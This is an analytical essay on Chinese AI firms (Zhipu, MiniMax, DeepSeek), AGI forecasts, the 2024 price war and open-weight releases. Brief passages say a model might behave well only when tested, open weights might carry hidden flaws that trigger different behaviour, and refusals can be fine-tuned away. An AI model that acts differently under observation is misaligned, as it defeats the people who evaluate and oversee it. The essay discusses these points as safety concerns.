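LatePost's most useful reporting on Zhipu was a July 2026 story about an internal letter from Tang. In it, he told employees that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns, under a plan called "Touch High". TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) summarises the story in English but doesn't name the reporter, so it can be credited to LatePost but not to Cheng.

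Tang set four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous systems of agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". He also named mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model reaches its decisions, as a major direction for safety research.

The third priority, self-training, makes the fourth, safety work, more urgent. If self-training means that a model produces and judges much of its own training material, people see less of what it is learning and need another way to check, perhaps by looking inside the model. It isn't clear how far Tang would go, because the summary mentions no budget or staff for the safety work and no result that would make Zhipu hold back a model. Six months after Zhipu went public, Tang also wrote to his staff that near-term business was not the priority, which is an odd message from a listed company. Yan had said much the same at the Beijing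 briefing, and investors had so far rewarded both of them for it.

Tang and Yang both spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's listing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) credits the transcript to Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心), an influential technology account, so this record doesn't come from LatePost either.

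No article or interview by Cheng about Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, can be confirmed. Wang moved the company away from general-purpose models and towards medicine, and in 2026 he told another outlet that the AGI story was partly a bubble.

### AGI and safety

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, Yan said that AGI was bound to arrive and that AI would become accessible to everyone, according to TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). He told Global Times that AGI would have to be infrastructure for all of humanity. In an interview with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, he traced his confidence in AGI to 2014, when he was an intern at Baidu and saw speech recognition improve steadily as the company added data and chips. He regretted that a Chinese company had found the scaling law so early and done nothing with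 it. Yan saw a shortage of chips as a reason to get more improvement out of each chip, whereas Lee had seen it as a reason to stop scaling.

In July 2026 Yan pledged to take no salary until AGI was achieved. The pledge probably costs him little, since a founder's wealth is mostly in shares, and it needs an agreed test of when AGI has arrived. In Turing Post's profile, his account of AI's three stages comes closest to such a test. In the second stage, models are useful but get 20–30% of tasks wrong. In the third, the error rate falls to about 3%, AI reliably outperforms the average person, and people spend more time with it than with apps that recommend content. This last criterion measures user engagement, which seems inconsistent with Yan's dismissive view of user numbers.

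Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was more guarded than Yan. According to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025), he said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He also found the concept too vague to forecast precisely. His caution is reasonable, but it makes his prediction almost impossible to disprove, since computers have surpassed people in some respects for decades.

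These are mostly claims about when AGI will come and who will have it. Yang said more about how to make models trustworthy. He told Overseas Unicorn in 2024 that interpretability is fundamentally a matter of trust, and that alignment has its own scaling law. He made the second remark while discussing hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, which he thought the right training data would fix.

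If he was right, safety would improve as predictably as capability, and a company could get more of it by spending more. That is plausible for everyday mistakes, which are common enough to learn from. It is much less convincing for rare, serious failures, or for a model that behaves well only when tested, since the training data may contain few examples of either. Tang's interest in mechanistic interpretability makes more sense for those cases. Yang was talking about whether users would believe a chatbot's answers. Two years later, Tang was planning systems that would act and train on their own, whose developers would need to understand why they acted as they did.

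For MiniMax, the more immediate safety questions concern Talkie. In December 2025, Chinese regulators announced stricter oversight of chatbot content about suicide, gambling and other sensitive subjects. Turing Post considered Talkie's main use directly exposed to the new rules. Yan has said that AGI must serve children and the elderly, and vulnerable users are most likely to encounter his company's models through a companion app. An interviewer could usefully have asked whether MiniMax would accept less engagement in return for fewer harmful conversations, especially as Yan says he doesn't care about user numbers.

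Yang spoke about alignment to Overseas Unicorn, Zhang's forecast reached English readers through Reuters, and Yan talked about AGI to Global Times and Luo. LatePost came closest to the subject with Tang's letter, which is more specific about safety research than any of those remarks. But Tang was writing to his own employees, so no interviewer asked him for a date or the name of a model, as Cheng had asked Lee.

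## DeepSeek, the price war and open-weight models

Kai-Fu Lee cancelled his largest model in May or June 2024, just as other Chinese companies were sharply cutting the prices of their models. DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng's research company, had set off the cuts on 7 May by releasing the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2. It charged 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens.

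Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)* ranks V2 fifth of the 54 models tracked at the time and gives it the same capability score as Meta's Llama 3-70B. Yet V2 cost about a seventh as much to use as Llama 3-70B and a seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The second comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, since OpenAI's price included any profit it was making.

ByteDance responded on 15 May with a price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens for its Doubao model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Alibaba Cloud undercut that the following week, and four hours later Baidu made its Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite models free. Zhao (2024), in *Igniting a price war in the Chinese large-scale model market!*, put Alibaba's largest cuts at 97% and ByteDance's output price at 0.6 yuan, which was probably for a smaller version of Doubao. Lim (2024), in *The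 race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, saw this as the usual way for China's biggest companies to fight off competitors.

### Efficiency or subsidy

DeepSeek could charge so little mainly because it had changed its model's design. A language model uses all the earlier text to generate each new token. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores a set of numbers for every token it has already processed. In a long conversation, these numbers take up much of a chip's memory, which limits how many customers the chip can serve at once.

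V2 used multi-head latent attention, which compresses those numbers into a much shorter list and expands them when the model uses them. This cut the store to 5–13% of its usual size. Where memory limits how many conversations a chip can handle, the chip could then handle roughly eight to twenty times as many. V2 was also a mixture of experts, the design Lee's company used, and activated only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token.

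Liang discussed the price war with 暗涌Waves in July 2024. He said DeepSeek had set its price at cost plus a small profit, and that the reaction had surprised him. He thought ByteDance was the first to really follow, cutting the price of its flagship model. He believed that the big companies' models cost far more to run than his, so they must be selling at a loss, as internet companies had done in earlier battles for users.

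Liang couldn't see his rivals' accounts, and the price cuts alone don't prove him right. KrASIA reports that Baidu had already reduced the running cost of its main model to 1% of the original figure, but that its price cut in November 2023 was only 20%. If other companies had made similar savings and kept them as profit, even a 97% cut might have left their prices above cost. When Baidu gave a model away, however, it lost money on every answer and had to recover it elsewhere, perhaps from customers who moved on to its paid models or cloud services.

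In March 2025, DeepSeek published better evidence about its own costs, showing that a day of running its V3 and R1 models cost about $87,000 in chip rental. Charging R1's price for every token would have brought in about $562,000. Its actual income was much lower because V3 was priced lower and the chatbot was free. The calculation also leaves out research, salaries and training. Still, the gap between cost and price was wide enough that DeepSeek was not relying on subsidy to sell access to its models.

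No LatePost article on the price war can be confirmed as Cheng's, so it is unknown whether Cheng attributed the cuts to subsidy or efficiency. The price war made the existing giants more likely to take most of the gains, the outcome Cheng raised with Lee in January 2025. A start-up that sold access to its models now had to match both DeepSeek's engineering and the giants' ability to absorb losses. DeepSeek was under less pressure because High-Flyer, Liang's fund, paid for its research. Yu reported in 2023 that DeepSeek had been founded to research human-level AI, so it didn't need a profitable product as quickly as 01.AI did.

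### LateTalk's technical episodes

LatePost's podcast, LateTalk, has run since about 2021. The show notes for *Episode 167*, a 2026 conversation with Yang Linfeng of the education company Onion Academy, list Cheng as host and as LatePost's head of technology reporting. Episodes 102, on open models, and 163, on DeepSeek V4, matter most here, but they can't be credited to Cheng as confidently because the programme has had other hosts.

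In the written interviews, founders usually have to defend their companies' decisions, while LateTalk's AI episodes often explain how something works and may have a researcher as the guest. Episode 102's guest was a doctoral student. In episode 108, Ma Yi, a professor who studies machine learning theory, discussed the history of intelligence and argued that DNA was the earliest large model.

The podcast also gives its guests more time. Episode 167 lasts 105 minutes, while the Fudan centre found that the average episode on the platform Xiaoyuzhou lasts 59 minutes. More than three-fifths of listeners there finish the episodes they start, so a guest can give a long explanation without losing most of the audience.

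But commercial interests haven't disappeared. According to the notes, Onion Academy paid for the episode with its chief executive. Cheng still raised the main doubt about the company's approach, which is that self-study may suit only a minority of children. Yang's claims about AI were modest for a sponsor, as he said it made producing lessons only 20–30% more efficient.

### What a company can open

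LateTalk released episode 102 on 25 February 2025, the day after DeepSeek began its Open Source Week. DeepSeek had promised to publish five code repositories, which it described as "small but sincere progress", according to The Standard's *DeepSeek kicks off Open Source Week*. The episode's guest, Wang Zihan, was a doctoral student at Northwestern University who had worked at DeepSeek.

People often call a model "open source" when the company has published only part of what went into it. Wang distinguished five things that a company can release:

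- A technical report describes the model and its training in words. Competitors can borrow the ideas but must build everything themselves.
- The weights let anyone run the model, or train it further, without the developer's permission.
- Inference code runs the finished model. Good code can make the same weights much cheaper to use.
- Training code shows how the developers taught the model, including how they divided the work among many chips.
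- The training data is what the model learned from. Outsiders need it to repeat the work from the beginning or to check what went in.

By the time of the episode, DeepSeek had published reports and weights for its main models. FlashMLA, the first release of Open Source Week, is inference code that runs the compressed attention introduced in V2 efficiently on Nvidia's Hopper chips. DeepSeek was already using it to serve its own customers, so the release gave competitors part of what made its low prices possible. Later releases that week included training tools, but DeepSeek didn't publish its training data.

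MiniMax's first open release, a month earlier, included only the report and the weights. That may be enough for a business that only wants to use the model, but a scientist studying why it behaves as it does would miss the training data most.

### Misuse of an open model

Wang also spoke about the risks, and said he had been harmed by someone's misuse of an open model. None of the founders discussed so far described being harmed by the technology.

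A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can look for abuse, close an account or change the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies other people run. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can train those refusals away, often with a small number of examples. If the company later discovers a dangerous weakness, it can release a safer version but can't recall the old one.

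Wang's levels make this argument more precise, because each kind of release carries a different risk. Releasing the weights adds most to the risk of misuse, since anyone who has them can run the model out of the developer's sight. Publishing the training data could make a model safer by letting outsiders find harmful material in the data, though it would also help someone build another model. A company that publishes weights but no data therefore accepts most of the risk of misuse and denies outsiders one of the best ways to check the model.

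One person's experience can't show how common such harm is, or whether a closed model would have prevented it. People misuse closed models too, but the company running the model can stop them.

### DeepSeek V4 on the podcast

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and LateTalk devoted episode 163 to it on 30 April. The subject shows how technical the programme can be, because the most important changes in V4 are in parts of the model that users never see. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's benchmark scores as competitive but short of the best, and its efficient handling of long texts as the real advance.

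V4 comes in two sizes. The larger, Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion for each token, while Flash has 284 billion and activates 13 billion. Flash is bigger than V2 but uses less computation per token. Both can take in a million tokens at once. This is most useful for AI agents, which carry out long tasks and add the results of each step to the text the model has to process.

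V2 had shortened the list of numbers stored for each token. According to the model card by DeepSeek (2026), V4 also compresses the store along the length of the text, so that one entry can stand for several tokens. It does this in two ways:

- Compressed sparse attention merges tokens and then looks only at a selection of the resulting entries.
- Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry, which leaves few enough for the model to look at all of them.

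If a model merged a million tokens in groups of 100, for example, it would have 10,000 entries left and make a hundredth as many comparisons for each new token. The merging may lose some detail. MiniMax had tackled the same problem with linear attention, which changes the calculation itself.

V4 also changes how information passes between the model's layers. It carries several streams of information in parallel and mixes them at each layer by multiplying them by a matrix, or table of numbers. Small changes in a signal's strength can compound from layer to layer. If every layer made a signal 10% stronger, it would be about 300 times as strong after 60 layers, which could make training fail.

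DeepSeek's solution was to allow only "doubly stochastic" matrices, which have no negative numbers and whose rows and columns each add up to one. Multiplying by such a matrix produces weighted averages of the streams and leaves their total unchanged. The product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the combined mixing has these same properties however many layers the model has.

DeepSeek chose Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, for V4 because of its speed and stability. Moonshot had already used a version of Muon for Kimi K2 in 2025, and K2 also used DeepSeek's compressed attention. Chinese competitors were evidently learning from each other's publications, which is one of the strongest practical arguments for openness.

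### Prices fall again

V4 brought back the price war. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that DeepSeek priced it low while American and Chinese rivals were charging more. By June, Chinese companies were offering steep discounts and trying new ways of billing to keep developers from leaving, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026). An updated Flash then pushed prices down further, which *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (Axios, 2026) described as a sign that some of the most capable software was becoming a commodity.

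The earlier price rises partly support Liang's view that his competitors were selling at a loss in 2024. But those companies may also have raised prices because their newer models were larger and did more work for each request.

Open weights add to the pressure on prices. Any cloud company can download V4 and sell access to it, so DeepSeek can't charge much more than the cheapest competent host. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the model under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use with very few conditions.

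### The argument over open weights

Liang didn't think DeepSeek lost much by giving its models away. He told 暗涌Waves that secrecy offers only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that even OpenAI couldn't prevent others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that kept learning, and that publishing its work helped attract such people. Yan Junjie made a similar argument about technical reputation when he said he regretted not opening MiniMax's models sooner.

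ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* sets out the wider case that open models speed up science, make AI more transparent and stop a few companies from controlling it. The benefit to science is the easiest to see in DeepSeek's case, since other developers have adopted its designs. Transparency is more limited while DeepSeek keeps its training data private.

It's less clear that openness pays. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that Chinese companies were trying various ways to earn money from open-weight models, but that nobody knew whether these would last. They also warned that the government's substantial support might not continue. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted that other Chinese laboratories had recently been moving away from open releases. It also reported DeepSeek's estimate that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, and suspected the gap was wider. A company that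 is behind gives away less by publishing its weights than the leader would.

Meinhardt and Nong thought the global spread of Chinese open-weight models might change whose technology other countries rely on, and might affect AI safety and governance. They advised policymakers to find out in detail how people use the models before acting.

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to China, which answers one common objection. It still can't easily tell whether the model has a hidden flaw or has learned to behave differently in certain situations. Access to the training data would help, but DeepSeek hasn't released it.
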